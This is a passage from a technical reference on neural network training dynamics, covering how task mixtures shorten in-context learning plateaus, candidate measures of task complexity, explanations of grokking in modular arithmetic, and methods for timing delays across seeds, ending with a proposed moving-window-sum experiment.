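### Training on several tasks at once

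Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found that mixing several tasks together shortens the plateau, whereas it should lengthen the plateau if complex data simply took longer to learn. In their tasks, each sequence contains examples of an unknown function, and the network has to apply that function to a new input. In linear regression, for instance, the function is a weighted sum of ten numbers, with new weights in every sequence.

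They trained a 12-layer transformer on six types of function, separately and in every combination. They counted a task's plateau as over when its loss fell below 80 per cent of the plateau level. The table shows the average number of steps this took for four of the six types.

| Task | Alone | With one other | With two others | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35,600 | 13,800 | 4,800 | 1,900 |
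| Quadratic regression | 17,100 | 9,900 | 5,100 | 2,400 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | over 1,000,000 | 26,500 | 6,600 | 2,300 |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 10 | over 1,000,000 | 60,300 | 9,600 | 3,200 |

Every run used the same total batch size, so each task in the six-task mixture got only a sixth of the data. The model needed about 2.3 million linear regression sequences to leave the plateau when trained on that task alone, but only about 20,000 when trained on the mixture.

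When the network was trained on one task at a time, quadratic regression left its plateau in half the time linear regression took, even though a quadratic function of ten inputs has 55 coefficients to infer and a linear one has 10. In the full mixture, linear regression left its plateau first, so the ranking of two tasks can depend on what else the network is learning.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some structure, that learning it causes the plateau, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier to learn. To test this, they took networks that had just left the plateau on one task and trained them on another. The second plateau was shorter than usual. But starting from a network that had learned to look up stored items, which requires an induction head, did not help much. The shared structure therefore isn't just an induction head, and they leave open what it is.

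The effect of mixing tasks may have little to do with attention maps. Mixing also shortened the plateau in Mamba and Hyena, which process sequences without ordinary attention, and in a small two-layer network that doesn't process sequences. Kim and colleagues did not measure how quickly the transformer's maps formed.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, reproduced the shorter plateau and derived a version of it for linear attention. They considered two linear regression tasks whose hidden weights vary along partly overlapping sets of directions. Suppose there are 12 directions in total and the tasks share four. A single task covering all 12 evenly would give each a strength of 1/12. In the mixture, each shared direction has a strength of 1/8, because both tasks use it, and each of the others has a strength of 1/16.

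Starting from small weights, the network learns the stronger, shared directions first. This also enlarges a value weight that every direction depends on, so the remaining directions then learn quickly. If $n_s$ is the number of shared directions and $n_u$ the number of unshared ones, the main part of the plateau shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_u/2}$$

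In the example, $\kappa$ is 1/2 and the plateau is about 12 per cent shorter. The largest possible reduction is about 17 per cent, and the plateau does not shorten if the tasks share nothing. Kwon and colleagues conclude that this confirms the shared-structure hypothesis in their setting. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, adding one other task shortened the plateau for linear regression by an average of 61 per cent, so most of that reduction probably has some other cause.

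The choice of tasks also matters. When Kim and colleagues combined quadratic regression with a task based on randomly generated languages, the plateau became shorter for the regression but not for the language task.

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit with arithmetic. Learning to find the maximum and the median alongside addition modulo 26 halved the number of steps to convergence. For most pairings, the paper measured the smallest network that could learn the task, not the delay. By that measure, multiplication helped with addition only when the modulus was not prime. Combining addition with a task that alternately adds and subtracts didn't help, even though the two tasks look alike. When addition was learned with the maximum and median tasks, the vectors representing the numbers became organised before accuracy on addition rose, so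 the improvement may have come from better embeddings and not from faster attention.

Training on one task can also help a model learn a later one. Baherwani and colleagues trained language models with 160 million parameters on nested brackets or a type of cellular automaton before training them on ordinary text. The models learned earlier to complete a repeated word, even counting the extra training, but showed no consistent gain at continuing numbered lists. This evidence is weak because the experiment used only four random starts.

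Less varied data can also shorten the delay. *Less Data, Faster Training* reports that repeating data speeds up learning on parity, modular addition and in-context linear regression. Mixing also speeds up in-context linear regression, so variety isn't what makes learning faster in general. Perhaps a repeated dataset and a well-chosen mixture both give the network some part of the task that it can learn early.

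### Which measures of complexity fit

Program length fits these results poorly. Adding lookup tables to the cellular automaton lengthened its rule but left the plateau mostly unchanged. For network size, Both and colleagues found something similar when they shuffled the addition table modulo 26, keeping only the symmetry $a + b = b + a$. Ordinary addition has a very short program and the shuffled table takes roughly 1,500 bits to specify, yet the two needed networks of similar size, and ordinary addition was if anything slightly harder.

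Leap complexity and sensitivity both increase with the number of bits in a parity, so they predict that $s = S$ is the hardest version of the linear-map task. Their predictions are better if we count the earlier outputs as inputs. Every output after the first is then a copy of one token, so its leap and sensitivity are both 1.

Globality degree predicts the right pattern without this change. The histogram already gives the parity of the whole input, so to find the parity of 15 bits out of 16, the network only has to read the one bit that is left out. The degree therefore rises until $s$ is half of $S$ and then falls, and maps with $s = S/2$ were indeed the hardest to learn.

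We can also measure the complexity of the attention map separately from the rest of the task. There are $\binom{S}{s}$ ways to choose the relevant bits for one output, so the number of bits needed to specify the whole map is

$$S \log_2 \binom{S}{s}$$

| Input bits | Relevant bits per output | Possible choices per output | Bits to specify the map | Learned within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
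| 8 | 4 | 70 | 49 | Yes |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | 146 | Yes |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 160 | Yes |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | 218 | No |
| 32 | 2 | 496 | 287 | Apparently not |
| 32 | 31 | 32 | 160 | Apparently not |

The number of choices per output doesn't separate the successes from the failures. Two bits out of 32 give fewer choices than three out of 16, but the network learned only the second task. The size of the whole map separates them better, except in the last case, 31 bits out of 32. Choosing 31 bits takes exactly as much information as choosing one. But attending to a single relevant bit gives the answer when there is only one, and reveals nothing about the answer when there are 31. The map's size may matter, but so does whether the network benefits from learning part of it. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and a failure within 10,000 steps gives only a lower limit on the delay.

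For cellular automata, the description length of the attention map doesn't explain the delays, because the same short description works for any row length. Context length fits the delays much better, because a longer row dilutes attention, as in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, while adding more tables does not.

The information in a single token fits the difference between copying and the moving-window sum, but it fits the results here less well. For a random table with four colours, once the table is known, one cell provides about 0.07 nats about the next colour in a three-cell window and about 0.004 nats in a five-cell window. Yet changing the window width mostly left the plateau the same.

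None of these measures can explain the effect of mixing tasks if we calculate them for one task at a time. The plateau on linear regression was 19 times as long when a network learned the task alone as when it learned five other tasks too, although the task's program, context length and information per token were the same in both cases.

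## Grokking and its relation to slow attention learning

Grokking is the delay between fitting the training data and getting new examples right. It could have the same cause as the loss plateau if attention also forms slowly during grokking. Researchers have studied grokking mostly in small transformers that learn addition modulo a prime, and they know in unusual detail what the trained networks compute.

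### Hidden progress in modular addition

Power and colleagues presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. With weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes. Yet the best-known run, on division modulo 97, used no weight decay.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible equations. Each input had three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. The network soon memorised the training equations, but its test accuracy rose towards 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs.

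The finished network adds by rotation, as on a clock face, where moving 5 hours on from 9 leads to 2. For the inputs $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency $k$, some wrong answers also come very close to 1. For instance, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 at $k = 14$ but −0.990 at $k = 35$, so adding the two cosines rules it out. The network used five frequencies.

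Nanda and colleagues turned this into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them instead of memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised the training data, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the rotation mechanism was already forming. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test loss dropped. The sudden drop in test loss therefore came after the network had learned the rule.

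Like the attention progress measure, these two measures require knowing the finished solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that researchers typically analyse the trained mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Such measures show what happened during a delay, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't predict when the delay will end.

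### Why generalisation comes late

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed that a network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and learns better ones later. Features are the quantities that the network's layers compute from the input. While the weights $\theta$ stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the network behaves almost like a linear model:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

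The gradients $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$ act as fixed features, and training only changes how the network combines them. With enough features, a network can fit the training examples without capturing the rule. Researchers call training with fixed features lazy learning, and training that changes the features rich learning.

The change from lazy to rich seems less clear-cut than this. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates the final layer of each network from the earlier layers. On modular addition, the composition of permutations and a three-bit parity, the features in the earlier layers improved gradually during the delay, while the final layer adapted to the training examples much faster.

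*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) questions whether the usual test of the theory works for transformers. Kumar and colleagues made networks lazier by multiplying their output by a constant $\alpha$. With squared error and plain gradient descent, this makes the weight updates grow as $\alpha^2$, so they divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to compensate. Adam already cancels most of the effect of $\alpha$ on update size, because it divides each gradient by its typical size. Under Adam, the correction therefore just changes the learning rate. At $\alpha = 2$, it cuts the learning rate to a quarter. It also cuts the effective weight decay to a quarter, because common software multiplies weight decay by the learning rate.

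With this adjustment, a larger $\alpha$ delayed generalisation in Singh, Misra and Orvieto's transformers, whereas at a fixed learning rate it sped generalisation up. This reversal makes Kumar and colleagues' theory a doubtful explanation of grokking in transformers, but doesn't refute it for the setting in which they developed it, a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent.

A different explanation starts from weight decay. If a network contains one mechanism that memorises answers and another that computes them, and both can fit the training data, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights with every extra example, while the weights needed to compute the answers stay the same size. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea, which implies a critical dataset size above which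 computing needs smaller weights than memorising.

The theory predicts that a network should stop generalising if it is trained further on too little data. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks with perfect accuracy and continuing to train them on a small part of the dataset. Test accuracy fell, which they call ungrokking. But the critical dataset size depended on the network's history. Networks that had first learned the whole dataset settled near 70 per cent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

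*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) relates the delay in grokking to the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. When the norm is large, many settings of the weights fit the training data but few of them generalise. Test loss is lowest at an intermediate norm. A network with large starting weights can therefore memorise the training data quickly but generalise only after weight decay has shrunk the weights. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

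Weight decay can't fully explain grokking either. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without any. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) also cite an experiment that produced grokking while regularisation pushed the weights to grow. They suggest that several mechanisms may operate at different stages.

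### Whether attention is the slow part

In the moving-window sum, the network has to pick out two tokens among as many as 32. A modular addition input has three tokens, and the two numbers always come first. Uniform attention puts two-thirds of its weight on those numbers, so the attention progress measure would start at about 0.67. By the end of training, the equals sign received less than 0.5% of the attention in Nanda and colleagues' network.

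Attention still has something to learn. In each head, the weight on the first number was approximately

$$A = 0.5 + \alpha\,(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta\,(\sin wa - \sin wb)$$

where $w$ is one of the rotation frequencies and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for that head. The weight averages one half but varies with the numbers. Multiplying it by the values produces terms such as $\cos wa \cos wb$, which the network needs to add the two rotations. Two of the four heads did this, and the other two mostly amplified the embeddings. The attention map therefore performs part of the arithmetic, and the network can't learn it separately from learning to add.

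Dong and colleagues' transformers learned modular addition with fixed random attention, and networks with no attention also grok. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, and Chou and colleagues both observed long delays in MLPs. Slow attention learning can't have caused those delays, although it could still add to the delay in a transformer.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto come closest to isolating attention's role. They applied layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, at different places in a one-layer transformer. The task was again addition modulo 113, with 30 per cent of the equations used for training, and most comparisons average five random starts.

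| Inputs that were normalised | Speed of generalisation |
|---|---|
| None | Slow |
| All attention inputs | Slightly faster than with none |
| All attention inputs and the MLP input | Second fastest of the four main designs |
| MLP input only | Fastest |
| Value inputs only | Much faster than with none, but slower than with the MLP input |
| Query and key inputs only | None within 10,000 epochs |

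The MLP seems to use the length of its input vectors as a shortcut for memorising. Singh, Misra and Orvieto found that rescaling those vectors to length 1 in a network without normalisation made its training loss much higher during the memorising phase, but that this effect shrank as the network generalised. Normalising the MLP input removes the shortcut, and normalising the values does so partly.

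Normalising the queries and keys caused a different problem, because it made attention sharper. The usual measure of this is the entropy of a row of the attention map:

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0.69 when two tokens have equal weights and 0.20 when the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Normalising the queries and keys lowered the entropy. Singh, Misra and Orvieto argue that the network then reads too little of one of the two numbers it needs.

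If so, attention can delay grokking by being too sharp, whereas in the moving-window sum it starts out too spread out. Lowering the softmax temperature helped on Hoffmann and colleagues' image task, but it would probably make matters worse here. Normalisation also alters the gradients that reach the embeddings, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of sharpness. Raising the temperature in the network that failed would show whether sharp attention caused the failure. A longer run is also needed, because 10,000 epochs is not long for grokking.

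A more direct test would be to give a new network the trained query-key weights, as Gopalani and Hu did, and see how much of the delay remains. In modular addition, those weights would also supply some of the arithmetic, so a shorter delay would be harder to interpret.

### Giving the network the right structure

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested whether the delay is the time a network needs to form suitable features. He trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with 30 per cent of the equations. To the usual loss he added a term that pulls together the final vectors of examples in the same group and pushes apart those in different groups:

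$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{groups}}$$

The correct grouping puts examples with the same sum together. One alternative groups them by their difference, $(a-b) \bmod 97$, which is wrong for addition but uses the same rotations. Another assigns examples at random to groups of the same sizes as the correct ones.

In a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe added two more. One groups numbers by size, such as 10 to 19. The other only pairs equations with their swapped versions, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Each run lasted up to 50,000 epochs.

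| Grouping | Runs that generalised | Typical time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 | 1 (median of 19,950 epochs) |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 0.80 to 1.22, depending on $\lambda$ |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Random | 0 of 20 | – |
| Similar size | 1 of 15 | – |
| Swapped pairs | 15 of 15 | 0.37 |

The features a grouping requires clearly matter. Grouping by difference is wrong for the task but barely affected how many runs generalised, while grouping by size nearly always prevented generalisation within the time limit. A random grouping, however, can only be satisfied by memorising, which works directly against the general solution, so its failure is weak evidence about what causes the delay in ordinary training.

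Although the correct grouping did better than random groups, it generalised less reliably than ordinary training, and the typical run was faster only at the largest $\lambda$. Howe attributes the failures to a side effect of the extra term, which made the weights two to three times as large. To test whether large weights alone could prevent generalisation, he forced ordinary runs to follow the same weight norms, and none of the 15 generalised.

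Holding the weight norm at 45 removed the side effect. All ten runs with the correct grouping then generalised, typically 8.6 times as fast as ordinary training. The companion paper reports that ordinary training with the same fixed norm was just as fast, so the grouping does not explain the speedup. The grouping did make the network less sensitive to the norm. Raising the norm by 10 slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, but slowed training with the grouping by a factor of only 1.22.

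The structure also helped most early in training. When Howe used the correct grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, typically 2.7 times as fast as with ordinary training. Applying it for 2,000 epochs slightly later gave a speed-up of 2.1 times.

These results support the idea that forming features takes up much of the delay. The swapped pairs are the best evidence because the only information they add is that order doesn't matter. But the results don't show that attention is slow, because the extra term acts on vectors that have already passed through both attention and the MLP, and it could have helped either. In the companion paper, an MLP without attention took a median of 10,900 epochs to grok, about half as long as the transformer. All of this comes from two preprints by one author, with 3 to 30 runs per condition and mostly on one task.

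### Grokking time and task complexity

Acharya and Dhakal varied the modulus $P$ from 11 to 97 in their MLP and trained for up to a million steps. The network failed to generalise when $P$ was below 23. The grokking delay peaked at $P = 41$ and disappeared from 67 upwards. So the delay didn't simply increase with $P$, even though a larger modulus seems to make the task harder by adding symbols and enlarging the addition table.

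They attribute the peak to the sharpness of the loss around the general solution. Where the loss curves very steeply, an optimiser overshoots unless its steps are small. In their account, the network reaches the general solution only after fluctuating gradients cause Adam to reduce its step size. They argue that for large moduli, memorising a table with $P^2$ entries becomes too demanding, so the network learns the rule directly.

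The amount of data is a simpler explanation for much of this pattern. A modulus of 17 gives 289 possible equations, 41 gives 1,681 and 97 gives 9,409. At the same training fraction, the network with modulus 97 trains on 5.6 times as many equations as the one with modulus 41. More data generally weakens grokking, and very little data may not be enough to learn the rule. Acharya and Dhakal instead attribute the failures at small moduli to embeddings with too few dimensions. But they found in their own tests that the required dimension grows with the modulus, so small moduli should be the least affected.

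The point at which the delay disappears is also specific to their set-up. Howe's MLP grokked slowly at a modulus of 97, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer did so at 113.

Power and colleagues varied the fraction of equations used for training while keeping the task the same, composing permutations of five objects. When they trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would multiply the time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training data tended to fall slightly. Because the rule stayed the same, no measure based on the rule alone can explain the change in generalisation time.

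Which examples a model trains on can matter even when the dataset size is fixed. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained on half the equations for addition modulo 97 and kept each pair a + b and b + a together, either in the training set or in the validation set. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. The same model and settings produced grokking with the usual random split.

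Under a random split, about half the unseen equations are swapped versions of training equations, so a network can answer them once it learns that order doesn't matter. The random split also covers more of the table, with about 3,500 distinct pairs ignoring order, compared with about 2,400 when swapped versions stay together. The smaller number can't be the full explanation, because Howe's random 30 per cent also contains about 2,400 distinct pairs and all ten of his ordinary runs generalised. But his networks and settings differed, so Tian and colleagues' networks might also have generalised with stronger weight decay or more training.

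Swapped pairs may also explain why some operations take longer than others. Power and colleagues found that networks generally needed more data for operations that seem more complicated or less symmetrical. For these networks, multiplication is almost the same task as addition, even though it looks more complicated. Every non-zero remainder modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying remainders means adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is $2^2$ and 3 is $2^3$, and their product is $2^5$, which leaves remainder 2. Because the symbols are arbitrary, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

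Grokking times are consistent with this. In Howe's companion paper, the median was 19,700 epochs for multiplication and 19,950 for addition. Subtraction was slower, and only three of five runs generalised within 50,000 epochs. Its rule is about as short as the rule for addition, but swapping the operands changes the answer, so the network may in effect have less data to learn from.

Some tasks have no grokking delay because the rule is easier to learn than the individual answers are to memorise. Howe found this for small parity problems and a simple artificial grammar. The delay therefore depends on how hard the rule is to learn compared with how hard the available examples are to memorise. A complex task can have a short delay if memorising its examples is even harder than learning its rule.

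### The same interventions on both delays

*Shortening the Loss Plateau*, a student project by Yue, Li and colleagues, tested some of the same changes on the online plateau and on grokking. Its results should carry about as much weight as a small replication, because the write-up reports no repeated runs or error estimates for its main comparisons.

The students reproduced Gopalani and Hu's plateau on the moving-window sum, then replaced the sum with a difference or a product. All three tasks need the same attention map. In single-task training, the plateau lasted about 16,300 examples with the sum, 34,600 with the difference and 93,600 with the product. Context length and pattern sparsity are the same in all three tasks, so neither can explain the nearly sixfold gap between the sum and the product.

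The amount of information one input number gives about the answer partly explains the delay. In Gopalani and Hu's version, where the inputs run from 1 to 16, one number gives 0.06 nats about the sum and nothing about the product. But it also gives 0.06 nats about the difference, which took twice as long to learn as the sum.

Training on all three tasks together reduced the number of examples each task needed, by 35 per cent for the sum and 86 per cent for the product. These counts include only a task's own examples, which made up a third of each batch. Measured in training steps, the model still learned the product faster than it did when trained on that task alone, but it took roughly twice as long to learn the sum.

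The students also trained a network on running totals and then switched it to the moving-window sum. Its attention map changed within about ten steps, with no plateau. Freezing the trained MLP gave the same result, but resetting the attention layer brought the plateau back. The students take the rapid change as evidence that attention doesn't limit learning, but the reset suggests that it does. Attention weights can evidently adapt quickly once trained, but take much longer to become useful from scratch. The two maps also overlap, since both tasks use the newest input number.

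To study grokking, they trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. Division alone took 334,000 steps to generalise. Training it alongside addition, subtraction and multiplication cut this to about 76,000, but slowed addition from about 57,000 steps to 104,000. Combining division with multiplication worked best, at about 5,600 steps, while combining it with only addition or only subtraction slowed grokking down. Division and multiplication both work on exponents, so they can share features that ordinary addition doesn't use. As with Howe's groupings, the extra training seems to help most when it requires features that the task can use.

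### Which lessons apply to online training

When Nanda and colleagues trained their network on enough of the possible equations, it appeared to learn abruptly instead of grokking, so the work on how features form during grokking may well apply to plateaus in online training. In both settings, useful parts of a solution can develop while the loss stays flat, and experiments that give the network one of those parts are more informative than measurements alone.

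The explanations of grokking based on memorised answers don't transfer to slow attention learning, and neither does the effect of the training fraction. Normalising the MLP input may not help much either, if it mainly helps by blocking a shortcut for memorising.

In both grokking and slow attention learning, measurements taken just as performance improves can be misleading. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the embeddings use. In MLPs, the effective rank when the network began to generalise was three to five times its final value. In a transformer, 87 per cent of the fall in rank was complete by that point, but adding layer normalisation alone reduced this to 25 per cent. An attention map could likewise keep changing after the loss drops, so a study of plateau length should track the map throughout training.

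Smaller initial weights may shorten grokking but lengthen the wait for an attention map. In the student project, shrinking the initial weights cut the grokking time from 334,000 steps to about 1,050, as the weight-norm account predicts. For linear attention without memorisation, the theory of multiplied weights predicts that smaller initial weights make the plateau longer.

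## Experiments that would test the link between delay and complexity

Most comparisons so far changed several things at once, such as context length and the number of sequences per batch. A better test would change one property of the task at a time and measure the delay the same way each time.

### What to measure

The simplest measure of delay is the step at which the loss falls below a set value. Choosing that value requires only the loss from guessing and the lowest possible loss, not knowledge of the solution. But this measure misses any progress made before the outputs improve, and a model that crosses the threshold may not stay past it. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained 50 two-layer transformers on modular addition. All 50 passed 95 per cent test accuracy, but 29 later fell back to that level or below. *Mapping the Emergence of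 Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a safer rule, which counts a level as reached only if the next three evaluations also reach it.

The attention progress measure detects earlier progress, but only if we already know the correct map. Attention entropy, which falls as attention becomes more concentrated, can be measured without knowing the map. When Baherwani and colleagues tracked it on the linear-map task, the entropy of two heads dropped just as the network learned one of the outputs.

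A head fixed on the wrong two tokens has the same attention entropy as one fixed on the right two. Baherwani and colleagues also averaged the attention map over a batch before calculating the entropy. If the relevant position changes from one input to the next, that average can look diffuse although attention is sharp on every input. Linear attention needs a different measure, because its weights can be negative.

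A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an intermediate step of the computation, such as a carry digit, from the network's internal vectors. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, sorting the points of a graph and finding shortest paths. No model saw any example twice. On six of the tasks, the best achievable loss fell slowly or not at all over a wide range of training budgets, then fell quickly.

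Researchers tested whether networks represented the intermediate steps of textbook algorithms by fitting a separate probe at each position and layer, with a randomly initialised network for comparison. Some steps became readable while the loss was still nearly flat, and the researchers call these quiet features. For example, when the task was to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum, the networks already represented, before the loss dropped, whether the previous number was negative. The largest sum ending at the current number became readable only during or after the drop.

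To check whether the networks used these features, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction each probe had found. Removing the carry direction in 16-bit addition raised the loss from almost zero to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The near-zero starting loss means this network had already learned the task, so the test doesn't show that a network was using the carry during the plateau.

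Probing for a feature requires a guess about the algorithm, and the network may use a different one. Many quiet features also became harder to read again in the models with the largest training budgets, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the network lacks a solution. Chou and colleagues use a probe that needs only the correct answers. They fit a new final layer to the network's last vectors and compare it with the network's own final layer. If the new layer does better, the vectors already contain information that the network's own layer doesn't yet use.

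The local learning coefficient estimates a network's effective complexity without any knowledge of how it works. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of a minimum. In the simplest case, this volume shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, halving $\varepsilon$ halves the area, so $\lambda = 1$. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ has a much flatter valley, with $\lambda = 1/4$. In general, $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error halves. To estimate it, Lau and colleagues sample weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, favouring low loss, and measure the average rise in loss:

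$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while training two small transformers. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, and most stages matched recognisable changes, such as the formation of induction heads. Training from other random initialisations produced similar stages. The coefficient might therefore detect reorganisation during a loss plateau, but it is defined only at a local minimum, and a network on a plateau may not be at one. The estimate is negative if the sampled weights have a lower loss than the current weights.

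The sampling can also go wrong in large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the standard settings move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. They add that the geometry alone can't identify which computation has changed.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the learning coefficient $\lambda$ helps explain delay by comparing grokking time with the change in free energy, $nL + \lambda \ln n$, in networks learning addition modulo 53. The relationship went in the expected direction but was weak, and the comparison included only the 168 of 500 networks that grokked.

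| Measure | What it detects | What we must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Better outputs | Loss from guessing and lowest possible loss |
| Attention progress measure | Attention moving to the right tokens | The correct map |
| Attention entropy | Attention becoming concentrated | Nothing about the solution |
| Probes for intermediate steps | Whether a given quantity is readable | A likely algorithm |
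| Local learning coefficient | Changes in effective complexity | Nothing about the solution |

For synthetic tasks with known maps, the loss threshold and the attention progress measure are enough to time the delay and check whether attention causes it. The other measures are more useful when nobody knows the correct map.

### Seeds and unfinished runs

Learning time also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the data. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with fewer than 12,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 10 or less. Ten runs that differed only in their seed began to succeed between about epochs 320 and 760. Training and test loss both stayed at chance level until then, so this delay was closer to a loss plateau than to classic grokking.

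Single runs in Ootani's data had suggested three striking effects, including that training on a graphics processor prevented learning, but all three disappeared with more seeds. Changing the number of processor threads affects only rounding, yet it changed the outcome in 49 of 300 pairs of otherwise identical runs. It had no detectable effect on the overall success rate.

Studies differ in how much variation they report. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the standard deviation of grokking time was typically 8 per cent of the mean, rising to 18 per cent near the settings where networks stop grokking within the time limit. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports 32 per cent for the rate constant in its formula for the delay. At 32 per cent, an average over 30 seeds would be accurate to about 6 per cent, easily enough to detect a doubling.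 Estimating success rates takes more runs, since Ootani puts the margin of error with ten seeds at 15 to 30 percentage points.

Leaving out runs that don't generalise within the epoch limit makes a task look easier than it is. In one comparison by Hampton and colleagues, only 8 of 25 ordinary networks generalised within 50,000 epochs, taking 37,350 epochs on average. Counting each of the other 17 as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952, which is still too low because those runs would have needed longer.

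Leaving unfinished runs out of the average can even reverse a ranking. Suppose all ten runs on one task finish at step 6,000, while on another task two finish at step 4,000 and eight are still unfinished at the 10,000-step limit. The second task looks faster if we average only the finished runs, but its average over all ten is at least 8,800 steps. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) leaves unfinished runs out of its averages but reports how many there were, so readers can see the problem.

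A time limit can make slow learning look like failure. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), no network with the largest weight norm generalised within 20,000 steps, and an earlier version of the work concluded that large weights prevent grokking. By 30,000 steps, 12 to 16 of the 16 seeds had generalised, depending on the learning rate.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* screened 1,000 runs on one task and analysed 30 that grokked clearly. This selection makes sense because its interventions required clear cases, but the sample can't be used to estimate the typical delay. To estimate that, a study should report the share of all runs still on the plateau at each step. If more than half of the runs leave the plateau, the median delay is exact, however long the others would have taken.

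### A proposed test

The following proposed test is original to this reference. It uses versions of the moving-window sum to independently vary context length, single-token information and the number of computation steps.

Each sequence begins with a list of random numbers from 0 to 16, followed by a separator and 16 outputs. Only the last 17 numbers in the list matter. Each output combines two neighbours among them, $a$ and $b$, using the rule

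$$y = b + g(a) \pmod{17}$$

where $g(a)$ is 0 if $a$ is below a threshold $m$, and $a$ otherwise.

To vary context length, the experiment uses lists of 64, 128, 256 or 512 numbers, with the irrelevant ones first. Counting positions backwards from the separator gives the relevant numbers the same position vectors at every length.

With $m = 1$, the rule is ordinary addition, and neither number alone gives any information about the answer. With $m = 5$, $b$ alone gives 0.47 nats of information about the answer, and with $m = 9$ it gives 1.16 nats. All 17 answers are equally likely overall for every $m$, so the loss from guessing stays at 2.83 nats.

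**Computation steps.** The basic rule uses one addition. A longer version, $3b + 2g(a)$, uses four but reads the same tokens and leaves the single-token information unchanged. For the network, multiplying by 2 or 3 may be little more than renaming the numbers, so a third version replaces addition with a random 17-by-17 table in which every number appears once in each row and column. Specifying such a table takes more than 400 bits.

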